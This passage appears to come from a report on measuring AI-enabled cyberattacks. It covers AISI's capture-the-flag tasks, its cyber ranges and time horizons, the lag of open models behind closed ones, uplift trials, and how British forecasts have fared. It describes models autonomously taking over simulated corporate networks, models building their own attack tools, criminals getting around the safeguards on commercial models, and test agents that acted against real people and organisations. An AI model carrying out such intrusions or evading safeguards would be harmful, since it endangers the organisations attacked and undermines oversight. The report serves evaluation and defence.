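The first improvement would be for developers and investigators to record the same things about each case. CISA's catalogue is useful because it records one thing, whether attackers have exploited a particular flaw. An equivalent record for AI misuse would need to include which models the attacker used, what those models did at each stage, whether there was a victim, how the case came to light and how strong the evidence was. Someone would also have to correct the entry when a company withdrew its claim.

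Shared definitions would also help. If MITRE added AI agents to ATT&CK, as Guru and colleagues want, different companies could count them the same way.

Anthropic could settle much of the argument about the rise from 33% to 56% by running its early 2025 detectors on activity from 2026 and scoring random samples of accounts from both periods by the same rule. If the rise remained, it would be much harder to attribute to better detection. Publishing the numbers of banned accounts and active users would also let outsiders calculate how common bans were.

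Estimating how many attackers developers miss requires records from both the developers and the investigators who work for victims. Suppose the investigators identified 100 groups of attackers that had used AI, and the developers had records of only 20 of them. This would suggest that the developers detect about a fifth of such groups. If they had records of 80 groups altogether, the true number would be about 400. This method works only if developers and investigators find the groups independently. When one tips off the other, as Microsoft did with OpenAI in 2024, more groups appear in both sets of records and the estimate is too low.

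Companies would have to share indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, more widely to match the groups. But these go out of date quickly, and Kutscher advises defenders not to rely on them alone because attackers change their servers often. Descriptions of behaviour, such as how an agent moves between systems, should last longer, though they are harder to match with confidence.

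Uplift would remain the hardest thing to measure. Investigators could record how long each stage of an intrusion took and compare cases with and without signs of AI. But skilled attackers may have adopted AI sooner than others, and they would have been faster anyway. It would be fairer to compare the same group's intrusions before and after it began using AI, but that requires timing data from the earlier intrusions.

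## How is a model's ability to attack tested, and how fast has it grown?

Before April 2025, no AI model could solve any of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. A year later, one model solved 73% of them. In November 2026, another model succeeded in all twelve of its attempts to break into a simulated company network that AISI had tried to make secure. Models have improved faster than the testers expected, and the testers keep running out of exercises that are difficult for the best models.

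Each kind of test leaves out part of a real attack, often a part that makes real attacks fail.

### Questions and captured flags

The simplest test is a set of questions with known answers. For example, a tester might ask which kind of flaw would let a website visitor read the site's customer database, and offer four choices. Question sets are cheap to run and easy to mark, but they don't test practical skill, since a model can name a type of flaw and still be unable to find one in a program. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute began in 2023 by probing models through conversation, then moved to exercises in which the model has to carry out the work.

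The first of these tests were capture-the-flag tasks. AISI now has 96 short tasks that each test one skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts them into four levels. The lowest suits someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Apprentice tasks require roughly one to three years of security experience, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten.

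In the spring of 2024, the best models could barely complete the beginners' tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, reached 73% at expert level in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's scores as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. That difference is too small to rank them, because Mythos Preview's score had moved by more than four points between the two reports. There are also few expert tasks. Only eight of the 70 tasks that AISI uses for comparisons over time are at that level, so each is worth more than twelve percentage points.

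Scores also depend on how many tries a model gets. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, draws on about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Most of them count the share of tasks a model solves in a single try, but one from OpenAI counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in twelve tries. A model that solves each task 20% of the time would score 20% by the first rule and about 93% by the second, because the chance of failing twelve times in a row is 0.8 to the twelfth power, or 7%. The second rule is more realistic for an attacker who can fail in private, such as one testing exploits in their own laboratory, than for one inside a guarded network, where a single failure may end the attack.

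A capture-the-flag task also leaves out most of the steps in an intrusion. A gang that has got into one machine at the freight company still has to find its way to the customer database, and a model that is good at single steps may lose track of a long series of them.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built its cyber ranges to test whole attacks. The larger of its first two, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. The model receives an objective and must plan and carry out the attack alone, using up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

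Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview that AISI received finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A model's ability can therefore change noticeably without its developer announcing a new model.

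Ten attempts is a small sample, and even if the two versions were equally capable, a gap as wide as three successes versus six would occur by chance more than a third of the time. However, the results on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", also suggest that the later version is more capable. The earlier version of Mythos Preview never completed this simulated attack on an industrial control system, while the later one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

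The early failures on Cooling Tower don't show whether models could attack an industrial control system, because the models got stuck among the ordinary office computers that lead to it. AISI found this with Mythos Preview, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the same of GPT-5.5.

Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model started with access to the network and was not penalised for setting off alarms. An agent can do well in these conditions by trying everything, even if its activity is easy to detect. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" systems by itself once someone had given it network access. Many real organisations would still fit that description. The freight company, for example, may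 have nobody who reads its security alerts at night.

The token budget had the opposite effect. Mythos Preview kept making more progress with more tokens up to the limit of 100 million, and AISI expects it would have made further progress with a larger budget. A run of that length cost only about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so a determined attacker could easily afford a longer one.

### Zero Energy

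AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the strongest models. It spent five months designing, building and securing a harder one, called Zero Energy. The American security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed its design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

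Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route to the goal planted by its builders, and it follows many standard defensive practices, including automated protection on its computers. The models received one objective, to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and no other guidance.

AISI announced the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The table lists them alongside the results from the earlier ranges.

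| Range | Model | Completed attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

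*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Headlines mostly quoted GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some compared those five hours with AISI's five months of work, but *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that this compares the time to pass a test with the time to build one.

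AISI was most struck that the models got in by forming hypotheses about the protected systems, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. In its threat reports throughout 2024 and 2025, OpenAI said it had found no attacker who gained a novel capability from its models. By November 2026, two of OpenAI's models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, were working out new techniques on their own.

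An important caveat in AISI's report is that an error in the setup gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The network was built without planted flaws, though real networks have many accidental ones like this. The models still had no passwords, but in effect they started as attackers who already had a foothold in the network. The runs are therefore poor evidence of how well models can break in from outside, but much better evidence of what they can do once inside. AISI will test breaking in and later stages separately in the next version of the range.

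The range also had no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. The median run lasted 15 hours, long enough for a competent team to act. AISI's test did not measure whether the models could have stayed hidden, which is probably the largest difference between the test and an attack on a bank.

The other caveats matter less. The software lacked fixes issued since September 2026, so the imaginary company was a couple of months behind on its updates, as many real ones are. One set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in a simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. The models also had no internet access, which real attackers would have.

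AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve them. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, might likewise have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Sol also belongs to OpenAI's cheaper line of models, so a few months of progress may not explain all of the jump from no successes to a perfect record.

Realistic tests can themselves do harm. In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's evaluations acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the details. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened its controls, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the change.

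### Cyber time horizons

A range tests whether a model can get through one particular network. AISI uses the cyber time horizon to measure how fast models are improving. This measure puts easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time a human needs to complete them.

AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its short tasks and had experts estimate the time for the rest. It then ran each model on all the tasks and worked out how long a task could take an expert before the model's success rate fell to 80%. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes, meaning the model would succeed four times in five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble AISI's. The figure does not measure how long the model itself takes.

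AISI then fitted a curve to the best models' results over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to every 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The difference between these rates compounds quickly. A horizon that starts at 16 minutes and doubles every *d* months reaches 16 × 2^(*t*/*d*) minutes after *t* months.

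| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 45 minutes | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 94 minutes | About 9 hours |

After one year, the faster rate gives a horizon about twice as long as the slower rate does, and after two years, more than four times as long. A model with the shorter horizon could do a task that takes an expert a short time, while one with the longer horizon could do a task that takes an expert a day. The table shows only the arithmetic, and AISI does not present its curve as a forecast.

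Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than either rate would have predicted, but AISI can't say by how much. Its collection has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. To find where a model's success rate drops to 80%, testers need tasks it often fails, and AISI no longer has enough of them.

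This happened even though AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the limit on the ranges. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, and because without it models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. The published horizons therefore understate what models can do. They probably understate the growth too, since AISI finds that recent models benefit most from more tokens.

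Other errors could make the estimates too high or too low. Another group of experts might have been faster or slower, AISI has few human timings for the longest tasks, and the curve is based on a small number of models. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of the models released before Mythos Preview is left out, so the trend does not depend on any one of them. The research organisation METR, using different tasks, found that horizons in software work had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. Two separate collections of tasks are unlikely to have the same accidental bias, so the rapid growth is almost certainly real, even if the exact rate is wrong.

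The length of task a model is said to manage also depends on the choice of an 80% success rate. A company using an agent wants it to be reliable, but a criminal with hundreds of possible victims may accept one success in ten, and at that rate the same model could complete much longer tasks.

### How far behind are open models?

Developers can't monitor open models, so how soon these catch up with closed ones matters. AISI tested two contenders for the strongest open model. One of them, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the ranges, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, but AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has so few of them. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had lagged closed ones by six to ten months.

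Open models were also cheaper to run. A run on a range that cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

AISI has not found that open models can repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview. In July, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models, both at developing exploits and on The Last Ones. This is consistent with the shorter lag of four to seven months, which would put an open model matching Mythos Preview between August and November, after Kimi K3's release in July. If the lag holds, an open model as capable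 as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027.

### Was Mythos overhyped?

Some testers have a model look for unknown flaws in software that people use, rather than in artificial systems. If the model finds flaws, its success is hard to dispute, but a failed search is harder to interpret because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. The number a model finds also depends on how much its users spend on the search.

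This problem affects the debate about Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced "a leap" in the model's ability both to find vulnerabilities and to exploit them. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests and had been released without disaster. In June 2026, Epoch AI examined the two abilities separately and reached a different conclusion about each.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined its fifteen or so benchmarks into one index, which put models on a common scale even if they had not all taken the same tests. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI also found two reasons the models had looked so similar. Some people had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. In other comparisons, both models had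 come close to the highest possible score, so the better one could not score much higher.

Newer tests left more room for scores to rise. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model descriptions of 41 real flaws in a browser component and awards partial credit for each stage of control it gains. OpenAI has since reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which leaves no room for a higher score. Benchmarks of this kind don't test whether a model can find flaws, because the model is given a description of each one.

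The evidence that models had become better at finding flaws was dramatic but ambiguous. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations. In April, the total was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above, as companies began using Mythos Preview to check their software. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for this work, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

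The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier tools were already very good. But curl is only one project, and an unusually well-checked one. When nearly all the flaws in a program have already been removed, testing a new model on it can't show whether that model is better at finding them. The startup AISLE reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised, but recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

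Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, and that its advantage in finding them was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That seems fair on the evidence available in June. A better assessment would require a more controlled test, in which two models search the same unfamiliar code on the same budget.

Ten experts at the security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the model missed 42% fewer real flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. It was better at reading code than at practical judgements, such as whether a command was safe to run. XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money, so the ranking of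 models can change when an attacker's budget is taken into account.

Testers can also use a working system of their own. AISI spent two weeks having models search a copy of its research platform for configuration mistakes, and fixed several real ones. By the autumn, the security company Irregular was testing models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol at every difficulty level except the hardest, where neither model succeeded.

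### Trials with people

None of these tests directly measures uplift, which is how much a model could help a person. Zorz notes, for example, that AISI's work on Zero Energy did not measure it. Measuring uplift requires a controlled trial that compares people with and without AI.

Very few such trials of cyberattacks are public. The RAND experiment described earlier is the most informative, but it was too small to establish much, and a bigger trial would be expensive. Suppose that 30% of people can complete an attack without AI and 48% can with it. Researchers would need about 110 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. To test for it separately in novices and trained people, they would need about 440 people in total, each willing to spend a working day on the exercise.

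Trials are also slow, and agents made RAND's out of date within weeks. Now that an agent can do the work, another trial of the same design would mostly test whether people can start the agent. A more useful trial would compare a skilled team using ordinary hacking software with an unskilled person using an agent, on a network with defenders.

### Measuring the cost of an attack

In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework for approximating uplift without a trial. It involves testing models on the bottlenecks described earlier, the stages that require the most resources from attackers, and estimating how much AI reduces those requirements.

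Test scores alone are not enough to tell whether a model would make more targets worth attacking. Suppose a break-in costs a gang $30,000 in skilled work: $20,000 to develop an exploit, $9,000 to move through the network and $1,000 to write the emails. A model that cuts the cost of the emails by 90% saves $900, or 3% of the total, while one that cuts the cost of the exploit by 90% saves $18,000, or 60%. If one attempt in five succeeds, the second model lowers the cost of each success from $150,000 to $60,000, and a freight company that could pay a $100,000 ransom becomes worth attacking.

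The method depends on knowing what attackers spend on each stage, which criminals do not publish. It also starts from attacks that people already carry out, so it could miss one that nobody has tried because it would take too many hours of tedious work. Finally, it needs tests that record cost as well as success. AISI's figures for Zero Energy are a start, since they include a cost of $168, which is less than most security consultants charge for an afternoon. To estimate uplift, AISI would also have to hire a team of human experts to attack the same network with ordinary tools, and record what they charged to get in.

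## What did governments forecast, and how have the forecasts fared?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published forecasts of AI's effect on cyberattacks in January 2024 and May 2025, and they have a mixed record. The NCSC correctly expected attackers to use AI mainly for familiar methods, starting with deceptive messages and research on their targets. It underestimated how soon AI would help attackers inside a victim's network, and how soon people without a state's resources could run ambitious attacks. A few of its judgements are hard to check because they depend on vague words such as "advanced".

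### What "unlikely" means

British intelligence analysts express probabilities in words, because a figure such as 55% would look more precise than their evidence allows. To keep the words consistent, they use a "probability yardstick" with seven ranges, which the government sets out in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
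| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

If the NCSC calls ten separate events "unlikely", about three of them should happen, so a single surprise is weak evidence against its forecasts. If the NCSC gives an event a 30% chance and a rival forecaster gives it 70%, the event happening favours the rival by only 7 to 3. A missed "almost certain" judgement is stronger evidence against the NCSC. If it rates an event at 97% and a rival says 50%, the event not happening favours the rival by about 17 to 1.

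Analysts can also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on how good their information is and how fast the subject is changing. The NCSC gave no such ratings in its two AI forecasts, although it warned in the second that "technical surprise is likely".

### The forecast of January 2024

The first forecast, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out three weeks before OpenAI and Microsoft published their first threat reports. The NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, but that some attackers would gain more than others. It estimated how much AI would help each of three classes of attacker.

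| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised criminals | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target (reconnaissance) | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and obtaining passwords (social engineering) | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, but starting low |
| Writing malware and exploits | Uplift a realistic possibility | Minimal | Moderate, but starting low |
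| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Taking data out (exfiltration) | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The entries show the amount of uplift on the NCSC's scale, where plain "uplift" falls between "moderate" and "significant". The levels have no numerical values.

The NCSC expected the largest gains in social engineering because chatbots could already write convincing messages without the spelling and translation mistakes that often reveal phishing. It expected gains in exfiltration because a model can summarise stolen files quickly and pick out the valuable ones. It expected malware, exploits and lateral movement to still depend on human experts, so any gains there would mostly go to attackers who were already capable.

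The NCSC thought that sophisticated uses of AI would require attackers to train models on good data, such as a large collection of malware. It saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states already had enough malware to try. It therefore considered such uses "highly likely" to be restricted to attackers with data, expertise and money, and unlikely before 2025.

The forecast also assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI". The NCSC warned that such a breakthrough could greatly affect the development of malware and zero-day exploits. Its only example of transformative AI was artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks.

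### The forecast of May 2025

Pat McFadden, a senior minister, presented the second forecast at the NCSC's annual conference. Tech Monitor quotes him as saying the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment.

The NCSC now expected the most important development to come from AI that helps find vulnerabilities and write exploits. It was "almost certain" that by 2027 AI would make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and "highly likely" that it would help skilled attackers find and use zero-days. Defenders would benefit too, but the NCSC saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for defence by then. It expected a "digital divide" between organisations that kept up and a large number that did not.

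The NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely in the period to 2027 and that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop".

### Which judgements held?

**Social engineering** described well what attackers first wanted from chatbots. Most of the state groups that OpenAI and Microsoft exposed in February 2024 wanted help with messages, translation or research. The term fitted less well as models improved at programming. Two-thirds of the accounts in Anthropic's study of banned users had used Claude to write malware. That sample leans towards programming, so it exaggerates the change, but the finding hardly fits a forecast of "minimal uplift" in tools for organised criminals.

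The forecast for **lateral movement** held for most attackers but not the most serious ones. Only 6.5% of the accounts in the same study had used Claude for it. But in the summer of 2025 one extortionist had Claude collect passwords inside victims' networks, and that September the Chinese group GTG-1002 had it try stolen passwords on one machine after another. Both cases fell within the forecast's two-year period. By the following summer, suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters were leaving AI agents to navigate networks that the affiliates often didn't understand. The NCSC had expected no uplift for less-skilled attackers at this stage of an attack.

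**Advanced uses** soon spread beyond well-resourced states. Nobody has reported one from before 2025, so the forecast was right about timing. GTG-1002, which Anthropic believes was state-sponsored, also fits the forecast. The extortionist does not, and neither do the students in Changsha or the lone French-speaking activist who used zero-days in 2026, though these last two cases came after the two years the forecast covered.

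The NCSC's reasoning about training data explains much of this error. None of these attackers is known to have trained a model. They used Claude, which Anthropic had already trained to write and run code, so they needed an account and a scaffold but no collection of malware to train on. The NCSC had partly corrected the mistake by May 2025, when it wrote that most groups would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open models. It still expected only highly capable states to harness AI's "full potential" in advanced operations, a forecast that can't be tested because nobody knows what the full potential is.

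The NCSC's 2024 forecast assumed no breakthrough, so whether it failed depends on what counts as one. If coding agents count, the forecast didn't apply to what followed. The fairer reading is that only artificial general intelligence counts, because it is the NCSC's own example and coding agents came from steady improvement over many months. On that reading, the assumption held and some of the forecast was wrong.

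The judgement on **full automation** has been the most closely tested. GTG-1002's operators approved the main steps, so that case supports the NCSC's forecast. But exploit_agent, the system Google described in November 2026, attacked without anyone approving any step. That attack was certainly automated and end-to-end, so the forecast is correct only if the attack was not "advanced". It probably wasn't, because the system targets unpatched websites and much of the AI-written exploit code from that autumn did not work. But the NCSC never defined "advanced", and a system that writes its own exploits would have seemed advanced to most people in May 2025.

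"In the loop" is just as flexible. If it means that a person approves steps during the attack, exploit_agent contradicts the forecast. If it also covers building the system and supplying it with an AI account, a person will be in the loop of almost any attack, and the forecast can hardly be wrong. The date is also unclear, since "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year. OpenAI's models have since taken over AISI's hardest simulated network without human guidance, but they started with access to it, so even that test was not a complete attack.

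In 2025 the NCSC thought it "highly likely" that skilled criminals would get around the safeguards on commercial models and on AI tools for authorised security testing, and offer the results to others. That prediction now looks very good, because the rise in attacks that the NCSC reported in November 2026 came largely from such testing tools. Martin writes that one of these tools, ARTEX, was reportedly behind a compromise at the European Commission. ARTEX is free, so criminals could use it without buying the kind of service the NCSC had predicted.

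### Did attacks become more numerous?

In 2024, the NCSC was "almost certain" that AI would increase the volume of attacks, and it wrote in its annual review that year that criminals were already using AI to do so. Its incident counts don't show whether the forecast was right. It rated 89 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports 80 for the year to August 2026.

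Neither the rise to 204 nor the fall to 80 is strong evidence for or against the forecast, because the NCSC counts only the serious incidents it hears about, and a few busy groups can change the total. The NCSC also doesn't count attacks that used AI separately. Of the incidents at large organisations, 88% began with phishing, the misuse of valid accounts, or the exploitation of public-facing applications or remote services, all of which an attacker can do with or without AI.

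AI could have added attacks while the total fell for other reasons, so the forecast of more attacks may well be true, but the total can't confirm or refute it. A judgement made with at least 95% certainty ought to come with a way to check it.

### The warnings of 2026

British officials' warnings became much more urgent after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On 15 April, two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), wrote in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, that the most serious attacks had for years relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that this was changing. In January 2024, the NCSC had expected such attacks to keep depending on expertise in the near term.

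The ministers wrote that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. AISI's February figure was 4.7 months, and it covered only cyber time horizons. A model that can complete tasks twice as long does not necessarily make an attacker twice as dangerous.

Despite the alarm, the ministers gave ordinary advice. They told companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain a basic security certificate and sign up for the NCSC's free warning service. They said the defences against AI-driven attacks were the same as those against traditional ones.

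In an interview for Sky News' *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (2026), Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called models such as Mythos "warning shots" but said that they were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities". He did not yet consider AI a national security threat, but he said that companies used to installing critical fixes within days would soon have only minutes.

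In May, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned of a "patch wave", a rush of urgent software updates as AI uncovered flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, Whitehouse thought that AI used by skilled people was also making attackers more likely to exploit flaws on a large scale. Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* gives an early sign of the wave, reporting that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had just fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos, compared with 22 found with an earlier version of Claude.

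The wave arrived within months. Horne said in November that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* on 3 November that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported its "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both reports can be true, because AI-assisted attacks can become more common before the total number of attacks changes noticeably.

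Horne repeated in November that the danger was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale. His point is a sensible guide to defence, since installing fixes promptly makes a company safer whether the attacker is a person or an agent. It is less reassuring about the size of the threat, for the same reason that OpenAI's finding about "old playbooks" was.

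On 1 December, after OpenAI's models had solved AISI's hardest range, the NCSC published the blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies, its advice was still to reduce what attackers can reach from the internet and to install fixes quickly, now within hours.

### Forecasts for 2028

The NCSC has replaced its 2025 forecast with the *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) assessment, which looks ahead to 2028. Three of its public judgements for that year concern states and critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies:

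- Attackers will use AI against known weaknesses in old infrastructure technology. The government passed this judgement to Parliament in July as "highly likely", according to EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026).
- Criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British infrastructure, also "highly likely".
- China, Russia and other states will "routinely" use AI in cyber operations to achieve their political goals, again "highly likely".

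The yardstick is useful only if people repeat its terms exactly. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an account of a speech Horne gave in June, describes the first judgement as "likely", which lowers its probability from 80–90% to 55–75%. The NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), makes the forecast sound more certain, because its headline has Britain "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years" and gives no probability. Horne's November warning of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents uses a phrase that isn't on the yardstick.

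The ransomware forecast has a date but doesn't define "AI-powered". Investigators could usually recognise malware that calls a model while running. But if the term also covers malware written with a chatbot's help, such an attack may already have happened without anyone noticing. The judgement about states is an even weaker forecast, because OpenAI and Google had already caught many state groups using their models by early 2025.

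The NCSC also has two views on who will benefit most from AI. In September, Dave Chismon expected it to favour attackers in the near term. In the November review, the NCSC wrote that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own their systems and can change them. Chismon's is the better short-term forecast. The long-term forecast depends on conditions the NCSC listed, including investment and clear direction. The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents, and £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for flaws in British infrastructure.

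### What others expected

New Zealand's advice became more pessimistic within two months. In April 2026, New Zealand's NCSC told leaders in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) that AI could find flaws, but that with frontier models other than Mythos, creating a working exploit was "not an automated process". By June, the agency was advising organisations in *Frontier AI* (2026) to assume that attackers would get in, because AI left less time to install fixes. Australia similarly expected AI to shorten the time attackers need to exploit a flaw.

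In September 2023, the US Department of Homeland Security wrote that attackers had begun testing malware developed with AI, which it thought could make attacks larger, faster and harder to detect. In June 2026, the United States joined the other Five Eyes countries in their warning about the coming months. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) calls the warning a rare joint statement. The five countries published it about two months after Horne said that AI was not yet a national security threat.

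European agencies have put more emphasis on fraud and organised crime. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wrote in October 2025 that AI-supported phishing reportedly made up more than 80% of social engineering worldwide by early that year. This fits the NCSC's 2024 forecast, but, as with IBM's figure for AI-assisted breaches, it is unclear how anyone could measure that share. In March 2025, Europol raised the possibility of criminal networks controlled entirely by AI. Two months later, the NCSC judged even a single fully automated advanced attack unlikely. The two assessments don't strictly conflict, because Europol gave no probability or date.

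The *International AI Safety Report*, written by about a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more cautious than the NCSC about AI's effect on cyberattacks. In January 2025, the experts described the risk from AI-assisted attacks as growing but still limited. In February 2026, they found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI, but could not say whether it had made attacks more numerous or more severe overall. They also knew of no attack that was autonomous from start to finish. Google's November case has made that last finding out of date. Their uncertainty about the overall effect fits the public evidence better than the NCSC's "almost certainly", although the NCSC also has classified intelligence that might justify its confidence.

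The experts were also unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

Chinese officials describe the technical danger in much the same way. In September 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI safety framework warning that AI could help attackers find vulnerabilities, write malicious code and send phishing emails, making attacks easier to carry out and harder to stop. Governments disagree about who poses the threat. The NCSC calls China the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and thinks it "highly likely" that China intends to. China's top intelligence official has warned about American AI models, a concern that Martin compares to those of the Five Eyes.

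## At what level of cyber capability do developers' safety frameworks require action?

Most large AI developers promise to act when a model could automate serious attacks on well-defended systems, or greatly help people carry them out. They disagree about how well defended the systems must be, how much help is enough to require action, and whose abilities matter. OpenAI and Google DeepMind once used a number to define how much help was enough, but both have since removed it.

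A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tracks and what it promises to do when they appear. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards.

### How a framework works

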